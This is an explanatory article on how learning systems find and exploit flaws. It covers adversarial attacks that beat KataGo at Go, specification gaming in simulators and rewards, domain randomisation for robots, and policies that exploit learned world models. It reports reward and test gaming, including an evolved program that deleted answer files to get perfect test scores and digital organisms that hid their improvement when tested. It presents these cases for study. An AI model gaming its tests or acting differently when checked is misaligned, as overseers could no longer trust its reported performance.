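| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
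| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. None of the later cyclic adversaries matched the original's 97% win rate, and at high visit counts they generally won less often. But none of the three defences produced what Tseng and colleagues had hoped for, a program that doesn't make mistakes people can easily avoid.

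### Why does the weakness persist?

In early 2023, Wu suggested an explanation in the same LessWrong discussion. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count its liberties, and in a convolutional network information travels mainly from neighbour to neighbour. A simple method is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total on. This works for a group with ends, but in a ring the count comes back to where it started. If the ring has six liberties and nothing records which stones have already been counted, a second lap brings the total to twelve. The network would then rate the ring as much safer than it is.

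A correct method would have to track where it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu guessed that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of games. The shortcut gives the right answer in nearly all other games, so training does little to correct it.

Some evidence supports this. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared a ring position with one that differed by a single stone, and found that the network's activity differed sharply in a few places in one late layer, but not in the layers before it. The network's judgements also began to improve within two months after KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea, but nobody had shown that the network counts liberties this way.

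The transformer's defeat shows that convolution can't be the whole explanation, though architecture seems to make a difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from positions with a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and it was retrained adversaries that defeated Tseng and colleagues' defences.

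With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate". They suggest that a player who meets only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may explore too little. This is plausible because if both copies rate the ring as safe, neither has much reason to try capturing it, and Go has no random element to produce the position by chance. But Tseng and colleagues reached this conclusion by elimination, without training a comparable program that didn't use self-play, and they acknowledge that the fault could lie in deep learning more generally.

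In Ju and colleagues' experiment, both networks learned by imitating a million human games, without self-play, and the convolutional one was still very vulnerable. The experiment was not designed to test whether self-play causes this flaw, and the networks were small, so they may have lost some games through general weakness. Still, the result suggests that a network can acquire the flaw from any set of games in which the position is rare. Self-play may lead to the flaw mainly because it doesn't generate the missing positions, however long it runs.

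Search doesn't fully make up for this, because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring until the capture is a move or two away, the search has to look almost as far as the capture to find the danger. More visits make this more likely, which fits the attacker's falling win rates in the table. But even with 10 million visits per move, which took over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of its 50 games.

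### Does it matter if the positions are rare?

A mistake that arises in fewer than one game in 1,000 hardly matters to someone using KataGo to study ordinary games. Players had used the program heavily since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. More search can be a good practical defence. Against the separate adversary in Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, raising KataGo's visits from 512 to 4,096 reduced its loss rate from 81% to 4%.

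The weakness matters much more against an opponent who wants to exploit it. The 0.1% figure applies to games between players who aren't trying to create a ring. Pelrine could create one in most games, and the bot's strength in ordinary positions then did little to protect it.

Wu gave a more recent assessment in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview that the Go website Go Magic published in March 2026, based on an undated podcast. He said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, liberties and surrounding groups, and there are too many combinations to cover by hand. People can often understand the idea from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

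KataGo's release notes for 25 May 2026 announce experimental support for training transformers but report no tests of whether transformers make the program less vulnerable to rings.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

An opponent trained for the purpose found these weaknesses in KataGo, which neither its own self-play nor years of public use had exposed. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo is not an isolated case, since *Approximate exploitability* used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero. The resulting opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

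Developers can also make such opponents part of training, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's exploiters, but this can take a lot of computing. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They conclude that finding more varied attacks with less computing would help most, and suggest that training against a large enough collection might eventually remove the weaknesses. Both Tseng's and Wang's groups also suggest trying population training or DeepNash's method in Go, but neither group tested them.

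One approach uses less computation because it doesn't train an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which the players do badly, without changing the players themselves. It can work with players of any design, whereas Wang and colleagues built their attack around AlphaZero-style search.

Testing against only one adversary, even a well-trained one, can give a misleading result. At 4,096 visits, the KataGo that had been through nine rounds lost only 4% of games to Tseng and colleagues' separate adversary, so a developer who ran only that test might have thought the problem nearly solved. The ninth adversary beat the same program in 42% of games, even when KataGo had 16 times as many visits.

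## What happens when the learner finds a flaw in the simulator?

KataGo's opponents had no errors in the simulator to exploit. Most simulators are less exact, so a learner searching for a higher score may find behaviour that the designers never considered.

The designers may have overlooked a legitimate solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for fast ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, with each foot touching the ground for a set share of the time. The researchers assumed that the robot couldn't walk if no foot touched the ground, but the search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

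The simulator's physics may contain a bug. In experiments published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that could jump. Some knocked two corners of their bodies together, triggering an error that threw them into the air.

The reward may also be badly written. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20% more than human players on average. Better physics would have stopped Sims's jumpers, but it would not have stopped the boat from circling, because circling would still have earned points.

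Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place surprising solutions on a spectrum and say they have no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. They put Move 37, which surprised Go experts when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, at the good end. A robot arm's solution to a stacking task is at the bad end. The arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block over instead. They also warn that a better learning algorithm can make a small mistake in the task specification more harmful, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

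### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example from self-play is a game of hide-and-seek that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Working mainly at OpenAI, they put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. All agents used copies of the same network.

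Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. At each later step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but they received no reward for using a box or ramp.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
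|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push ramps up to the shelters and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the shelters | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | 458 million |

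All of these figures are approximate, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. In a separate comparison of training settings, Baker and colleagues say that stage 4 took 132 million games, or 34 hours.

The researchers had expected stage 4 to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But a seeker could still drag a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. If a seeker held on to the box it was standing on, the box moved too, as if someone could stand in a cart and move it by pulling on the handle.

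Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's announcement, lists three other flaws that the agents found. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area. Seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders also occasionally took a box and kept running, before the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area.

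The agents also found a strategy that didn't depend on such an error. In a variant where seekers collected food and hiders tried to protect it, Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, then boxed them in.

### Why competition helps to find flaws

Once the hiders had locked away the ramps, the seekers could lose a point at nearly every step after the preparation period. If they never saw a hider, they would score −144. If box surfing gave them a clear view for the last 50 steps, they would score −44. Training reinforces whatever produced that gain, whether it was a clever use of a ramp or an error in the physics.

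Before the hiders learned to lock the ramps, surfing would have helped the seekers little, because they could already get in using a ramp. So each side's improvements change which flaws are worth finding. A learner training alone may stop looking once it finds a good enough solution, whereas in a competitive game the opponent keeps learning to counter such solutions.

Opponents can also learn to block an exploit. The hiders made surfing harder by locking the boxes, without anyone correcting the physics. But teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence.

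More training and more variety helped the agents reach the later stages. Agents trained on smaller batches of experience never reached stage 4. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the number of agents, the boxes and the starting positions, only two stages appeared. The same conditions therefore produced both the most inventive play and box surfing.

### Flaws without self-play

A learner can find a flaw in the simulator without competing against an opponent. Most of Lehman and colleagues' examples come from digital evolution, in which a program makes many candidate solutions, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. The program usually just scores each candidate on a fixed test.

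| Task | Flaw | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Swim quickly | Small errors in calculating fast movement added up | Creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water |
| Move a soft body across the ground | The simulator used larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells | Tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps and vibrated along as the simulator pushed them out |
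| Stop an aircraft gently as it lands | Very large forces overflowed the computer's number format and became zero | Braking so violent that the simulator recorded no force at all |
| Score points in the video game Q*bert | A certain sequence of moves stopped the game from advancing to the next level | A score of nearly a million, when the previous record was about 24,000 |

Some exploits had effects beyond the task itself. In an experiment on repairing faulty software, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, which caused the test to give perfect scores to that program and to others in its generation. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player made moves extremely far away. The opposing programs lost because they ran out of memory and crashed while expanding their stored boards to include those moves. Neither evolved program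 needed any notion of files or memory, because selection favoured whatever raised the score.

Correcting one flaw may expose another. Physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point. After they patched their model, the program found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration. In a study of mutation, Charles Ofria tested digital organisms separately and removed any that had started to reproduce faster. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test's inputs, which hid their improvement. Ofria eventually found a fix, and Sims's creatures evolved realistic ways of moving after he corrected the physics. Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 stories in their collection from 90 submissions, so it shows how varied these failures are, but not how often they happen.

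Reinforcement learning without an opponent can have the same problem. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gives an example in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. Lambert and colleagues carefully tuned an algorithm that trained a simulated cheetah. The cheetah learned to move in an unintended way, which DeepMind included in its list of specification gaming examples. Lambert sees such cases as over-optimisation, in which odd features of a simulator make strange behaviour very effective.

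### The gap between simulation and reality

For a robot, the difference between simulation and reality provides some protection. A simulated creature that flies by knocking its own corners together could not fly outside the computer. Lambert notes that software lacks this protection, because a program that manages email or a bank account acts in the digital world where its exploits work. The Q*bert program likewise earned its points in the actual game, not a simulation of it.

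The same gap is a problem for engineers who want a robot to use what it learned in simulation. Training on a real robot is slow and can damage it, but a policy trained in simulation may overfit to the simulated physics. Overfitting can happen on real hardware too. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that evolved on a physical chip, relied partly on that chip's manufacturing quirks, and worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

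One remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulation with different physical settings, much as Other-Play scrambled the colours in Hanabi. The aim is to find

π* = argmax over π of E_ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is one set of physical settings, such as friction and weight, J is the expected score of policy π under those settings, and E_ξ averages over the versions used in training. Suppose a robot scores 10 with an ordinary walk in every version, while a sliding trick scores 15 when friction is unrealistically low and 0 otherwise. Training in a single low-friction simulation would favour sliding. If only a fifth of the versions have low friction, sliding averages 3 points, so training across all of them favours walking. Sliding would have the higher average only if it worked in more than two-thirds of the versions.

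*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) varied a typical set of properties. It randomised the ball's mass, friction and bounce, and made the simulated ground slightly uneven even though the real field was flat.

OpenAI had used the method for a harder task six years earlier. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand to manipulate a cube, entirely in simulation. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the learned policy only had to handle the cube. "Automatic domain randomisation", rather than self-play, supplied increasingly varied and difficult simulations as training went on.

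The policy network had a memory, which let it adjust to how the hand and cube behaved during an attempt. This helps because the best action may depend on friction or weight, which the network can't know in advance. Akkaya and colleagues also made the simulation more accurate. They sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, found that the joints moved differently, and added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers. This improved performance significantly, so randomisation doesn't fully explain the hand's success.

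### Self-play on real robots

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) combined randomised simulation with competition. They trained two small drones to race each other in simulation, then flew the resulting policies on real drones without further training. The drones had separate networks that learned at the same time, so the method is closely related to self-play. Each drone earned 10 points for passing through a gate in the lead, 5 for passing through it behind its opponent, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and sharp turns.

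For comparison, Pasumarti and colleagues trained a drone alone and rewarded it for progress towards the next gate. Both methods used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. On the real track, the drone trained by competition crashed less often than the drone trained alone. Its average speed was also closer to its simulated speed, differing by 0.43 metres per second compared with 0.76. Pasumarti and colleagues think an opponent's changing behaviour may act as extra randomisation, but they didn't test this.

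The drone trained by competition could still crash against an unfamiliar opponent. In three real races, it faced an erratic drone whose policy had transferred badly. The competition-trained drone crashed every time, twice after taking a clear lead, and all three races were draws.

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports a more ambitious attempt. The company took a model trained on human videos, simulation and other data, and had it play soccer in simulation against recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. Over 140 simulated years, it learned to walk, get up after falling, dribble, shield the ball and tackle. Skild then transferred the policy to a humanoid robot and published a video of it playing. The video is evidence that some of the behaviour can transfer, but it doesn't show how reliably. Skild, which sells robot software, gave no match results, success rates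 or comparisons with other methods.

Academic groups have tried several ways to make the transfer from simulation to the real world safer or more reliable. *RoboStriker* (2026), a humanoid boxing project, restricts self-play to a limited range of movements and handles balance separately, because humanoids are fragile. Zhao, Li and colleagues trained teams of robot cars from unusual starting states as well as ordinary ones, and report in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) that this improved real-world performance by 20%.

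### What randomisation cannot fix

Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) found a clear limit to randomisation. In *KlaskTron*, they built a robot to play KLASK, a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move their strikers and knock a ball into each other's goal. They trained the robot by self-play against a pool of its past versions, choosing recent ones more often.

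At first, Ramachandran and colleagues' simulated motors followed commands almost perfectly. Policies trained this way failed immediately on the real robot, even with domain randomisation. The randomised settings they list are friction, bounce and the ball's mass, none of which changes how the motors respond, so the policies had always practised with the same unrealistic motors.

Next, they recorded less than half an hour of real motor movement and trained a small network to predict how the motors would respond to commands. With this network in the simulator, the policy worked on the real robot without further training, even with domain randomisation turned off. Varying the motors' strength and delay might also have helped, but the experiment didn't test that. A learned motor model can have errors too.

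The robot still won only one of ten games against a recreational human player. It often chose the right direction and speed but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres, partly because the striker lagged about 0.4 centimetres behind its magnet when changing direction.

Hide-and-seek also had a flaw that randomisation did not remove. Baker and colleagues randomised the walls, boxes and starting positions, but agents could still surf on boxes because every version let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Varying the physics does not correct a bad reward either, since the CoastRunners boat would have the same reason to circle in heavier water.

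Engineers can vary only the features they have thought to include. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026), a humanoid soccer project, the range of simulated rolling resistance covered how quickly a real ball slowed down, but the real ball left the robot's foot faster than the simulated one. The researchers explain that a real ball squashes when kicked, while the simulated ball was rigid in every version.

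## What happens when the simulated world is itself learned?

A network trained on recordings of real kicks could learn how a ball squashes without anyone programming it, much as the KLASK robot's builders used a network to imitate its motors. A world model learns the whole environment this way, and a policy can then practise on the model's predictions.

### Learning from imagined rollouts

A typical system repeats four steps:

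1. **Collect.** Run the current policy in the real environment and record the observations, actions and rewards.
2. **Fit.** Train the world model to predict, from the history so far and the next action, what the policy will observe and what reward it will get.
3. **Imagine.** Start from a recorded situation. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy picks its next action from that prediction. Train the policy on many of these imagined rollouts.
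4. **Repeat** with the improved policy.

"Real" in this context means the environment the policy is meant for, even if that is a video game.

After the first step of imagined practice, the model is predicting from its own predictions, so small errors can grow. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows a rollout in which the predicted and true rewards differ by 0.04 in the first frame and by 1.3 in the tenth.

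### MuZero and Dreamer

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, uses a learned model only to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did for a position. MuZero then runs much the same search as AlphaZero, but uses the second part to move from one hidden state to the next instead of applying the game's rules.

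The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to good predictions. To train the model, the program takes a position from a recorded game, feeds in the next five moves that were actually played, and compares its predictions with what happened:

l = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖², summing over k from 0 to 5

Here r, v and p are the predicted reward, value and move probabilities k moves ahead. Their targets are the actual reward u, the game's final result z, and the share π of the search that went to each move. Each ℓ measures the mismatch between a prediction and its target, and the last term again penalises large weights.

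In board games, then, only the policy target π depends on the learned model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that giving up a rook wins. The search recommends the sacrifice, MuZero plays it in a real game and loses, and that defeat goes into the next round of training. Atari games can go on for a long time, so the value target z combines some real rewards with the search's estimate of what will follow, which makes it less independent of the model.

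Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the exact rules, even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. MuZero also set a record average score across 57 Atari games, but extra search helped much less there, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues think errors in the model may be the reason.

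The Dreamer programs rely on the model much more. As Liu and colleagues explain, the policy in DreamerV3 learns entirely from imagined rollouts, with rewards that the model predicts. Real play only supplies data for training the model. If the model overestimates the reward for some action, training reinforces that action until real experience corrects the model.

Training in a learned world can still work very well. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get diamonds, and each game uses a new, randomly generated world. Every DreamerV3 agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps.

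### The Doom experiment

An early experiment clearly showed what can go wrong. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

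The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. The second network then replaced the game, and an evolutionary algorithm trained a controller in this simulation to survive for as long as possible. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, according to *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper.

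In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller's movements extinguished it. Neither is possible in the real game. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, such policies usually work by leaving the situations that the model learned from. The controller also received the predicting network's hidden state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

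Their remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. The network outputs several possible next frames with probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing among them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested each one in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score | Spread of real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
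| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | ±58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | ±50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | ±511 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | ±556 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | ±139 |
| Random play | – | 210 | ±108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the end of the imagined game but did no better than random play in the real one. At 0.10, they needed no trick to survive because the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. According to *World Models*, the network had so little randomness that it never switched from predicting no fireball to predicting one.

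At a sampling temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. At 1.30, the imagined game was so erratic that the controller learned a safer but less successful style.

Of these controllers, the one with the highest imagined score did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the best setting because they could test the controllers in that game. The noise made the model's errors harder to exploit, much as domain randomisation does for a physics engine, but did not remove them.

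This can happen even when a model isn't especially bad. Suppose 100 policies are all really worth 10 points, and the model's estimates contain normally distributed random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The policy with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 12.5 points. With 10,000 policies, it will appear to be worth about 13.9. A more thorough search therefore overestimates the chosen policy by more, even though the model is no less accurate.

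### Would a better model solve the problem?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, defines model exploitation by asking whether the model puts policies in the right order. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state after each action. Let J_T(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards discounted, if the world behaves as T predicts. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

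J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Suppose a robot uses a learned model of the world to choose between carrying a cup around a table and carrying it straight through the table's corner. Going around is worth 8 points in both the model and reality. The model has learned collisions badly, so it values going through at 10, when it is really worth 1. This is a reversal, because the worse policy looks better in the model. If the model had valued going around at 5 and going through at 0, both estimates would be wrong, but the robot would still choose to go around.

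The paper's main theorem leaves out two cases. In one, all the policies have the same value under one of the transition models, so there is nothing to reverse. In the other, both transition models rank all the policies in the same order. For every other pair of transition models, a reversal must exist if the set of available policies contains some policy together with every slight adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. The theorem still holds when the search is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

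The proof can be pictured using a map where each location is a policy and the height of the ground is that policy's value. The learned model and reality give this map two different landscapes. If the steepest way up differs between them at any point, some small step from there goes up in one landscape and down in the other, so the two landscapes rank the policies at either end of that step in opposite orders, which is a reversal. If the steepest way up is the same everywhere, the paper proves that both landscapes rank all the policies identically.

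Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result for two reward functions in 2022, and the new theorem includes theirs as a special case. Rewards, though, allow a partial exception when a learner can choose only from a finite list of policies. Apart from some degenerate cases, there is then always a different, non-trivial reward that never reverses the original reward's ranking of any two policies on the list. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample showing that this guarantee does not extend to transition models.

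The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. It proves that a reversal exists, but the reversal may be tiny or involve two policies that nobody would use. The best policy in the model can still be the best one in reality. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and continuous environments remain for later work.

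A more practical question is when large reversals are impossible. The paper's answer depends on three quantities:

- ε is the tolerance. A reversal counts only if both differences in value are greater than ε.
- δ is the model's worst error. For each state and action, it measures how much probability the model assigns to the wrong next states, and takes the largest amount.
- The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is 100 steps.

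If every reward is between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

With a tolerance of 1 point, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. The same tolerance is also stricter at the longer horizon, because 1 point is about 9% of the maximum return at 11 steps but only 1% at 101.

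The square root appears because taking more steps increases both the chance of a model error and the amount of reward it can affect. Over H steps, the chance that the model has gone wrong is roughly δ × H, and once it has, up to H points of reward may be wrong. The possible error in the total reward is therefore about δ × H², which stays below ε if H is less than √(ε/δ). The paper offers this limit as a rule of thumb.

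### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to keep imagined rollouts short and start them from recorded situations, so that the policy never gets far from something that really happened. But a short rollout ends before many of the rewards arrive, so a value function has to estimate the remaining rewards, and its estimates can be wrong too.

Designers can also shorten the effective horizon by lowering the discount factor. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues that a shorter horizon works better when data is scarce. But this makes the policy short-sighted. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, so it has almost no influence on the policy.

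Another defence is to detect when the model is guessing. Liu and colleagues train several small networks alongside the world model to predict what comes next, and measure how much they disagree:

u(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

K is the number of networks, fₖ is network k's prediction for action a in state s, and f̄ is the average prediction. The disagreement is 1 if three networks predict 4, 5 and 6, and 16 if they predict 1, 5 and 9. Predictions tend to differ more where the networks had less training data.

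Disagreement between the networks normally grows as a rollout goes on, so Liu and colleagues compare each imagined state with others at the same step. They flag states where the disagreement is unusually high and discard a rollout if they flag too many of its states. In tests on a driving simulator, their agent covered 502 metres, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but similar per metre. The extra networks need computing power, and agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

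A program can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward of uncertain rollouts instead of discarding them. Suppose a familiar route is worth 5 points with no disagreement, and an unfamiliar one has an average estimate of 8 and a penalty of 4, which leaves 4. The policy takes the familiar route, and loses 3 points if the other route really was worth 8. MOReL, a stricter version, treats highly uncertain steps as dead ends. Robust planning methods go further and optimise for the worst case among the plausible models. All of these methods can rule out good policies just because the data doesn't cover them.

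Collecting new real data addresses the cause more directly. If the Doom controller had gone back to the real game, the monsters would have kept firing, and the model could have learned that the controller's trick didn't work. Some methods therefore send the learner towards uncertain situations. Liu and colleagues also do this, adding a bonus for disagreement while filtering out the least reliable rollouts. Collecting real data, however, requires more of the slow and possibly dangerous practice that the world model was supposed to replace.

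Fresh data may also contain too few examples of what the model must learn to predict. In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) trained DreamerV3 in a simulated maze where rewards were very rare. After 500,000 real steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50, about 50 times the 0.030 average in the recorded experience. When the maze gave frequent rewards, the difference between the two averages stayed below 0.05.

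This is a single-author preprint with five training runs on its main task, so it is weak evidence about how often such gaps occur. The ratio looks dramatic partly because the real reward was almost zero. Khassanov proposes three fixes that would together reduce the gap about fourteenfold, but that figure is a model's prediction.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave the Dreamer 4 program the task of obtaining diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They restricted it to a fixed set of recordings because letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world is often unsafe.

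Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict video. It then also learns to predict the players' actions and rewards, which gives it a policy that imitates the players. Finally, reinforcement learning improves the policy using rollouts generated by the world model. Training never tests the model's predictions by running the game.

Several design choices limit the damage from errors. Imagined rollouts start from recorded situations, and training penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, much like the human anchor in Diplomacy. Hafner and colleagues also add slight noise to the past frames that the model receives, so that it learns to cope with imperfections in its own output. During reinforcement learning, the program uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. The researchers did this to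 give different tasks equal weight, but it should also limit the effect of one wildly overestimated reward.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning from recordings alone. It also substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that used 100 times as much data. Its success in the actual game shows that the policy had learned more than how to exploit its world model.

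The safe-horizon formula would not have predicted this. Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If rewards were between 0 and 1, ruling out reversals of more than 1 point would require a worst error of about 0.000009. Even a tolerance of 33 points, a tenth of the maximum total, would require about 0.0003. The model would have to be that accurate in every state, including those the policy never visits, which is hardly plausible for Minecraft. The formula guarantees safety when its condition holds, but a model that fails the condition can still be accurate enough in the states the policy does visit.

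### Training in generated worlds

Dreamer 4's world model imitates one game. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates new 3D worlds in real time from a text prompt or an image, so it could give agents a much wider range of practice. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) reports a first attempt to use it this way. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is built on the company's Gemini language model and plays 3D games through a keyboard and mouse.

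After learning from human play, SIMA 2 can practise without new demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. This resembles self-play between a proposer and a solver, except that training changes only the solver.

The team first tried the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually succeeded at all of them. Its average score rose above that of people with hours of experience in the game.

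Because Gemini gave both the training rewards and these scores, an agent that had only learned to get high scores from Gemini would also have seemed to improve. Progress through the game is better evidence. After practising tasks that Gemini chose, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 when people gave it instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

SIMA 2 practised in city scenes in Genie 3, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it in natural scenes on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

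The test scenes were new to the agent, but Genie 3 had generated them and Gemini scored the attempts. The experiment therefore shows that practice in some generated worlds can help in others, but not how much it would help outside them. Most of the tasks involved navigation, which probably suits Genie 3. Hafner and colleagues say that models of its kind still simulate the precise physics of handling objects poorly, which limits their value for training.

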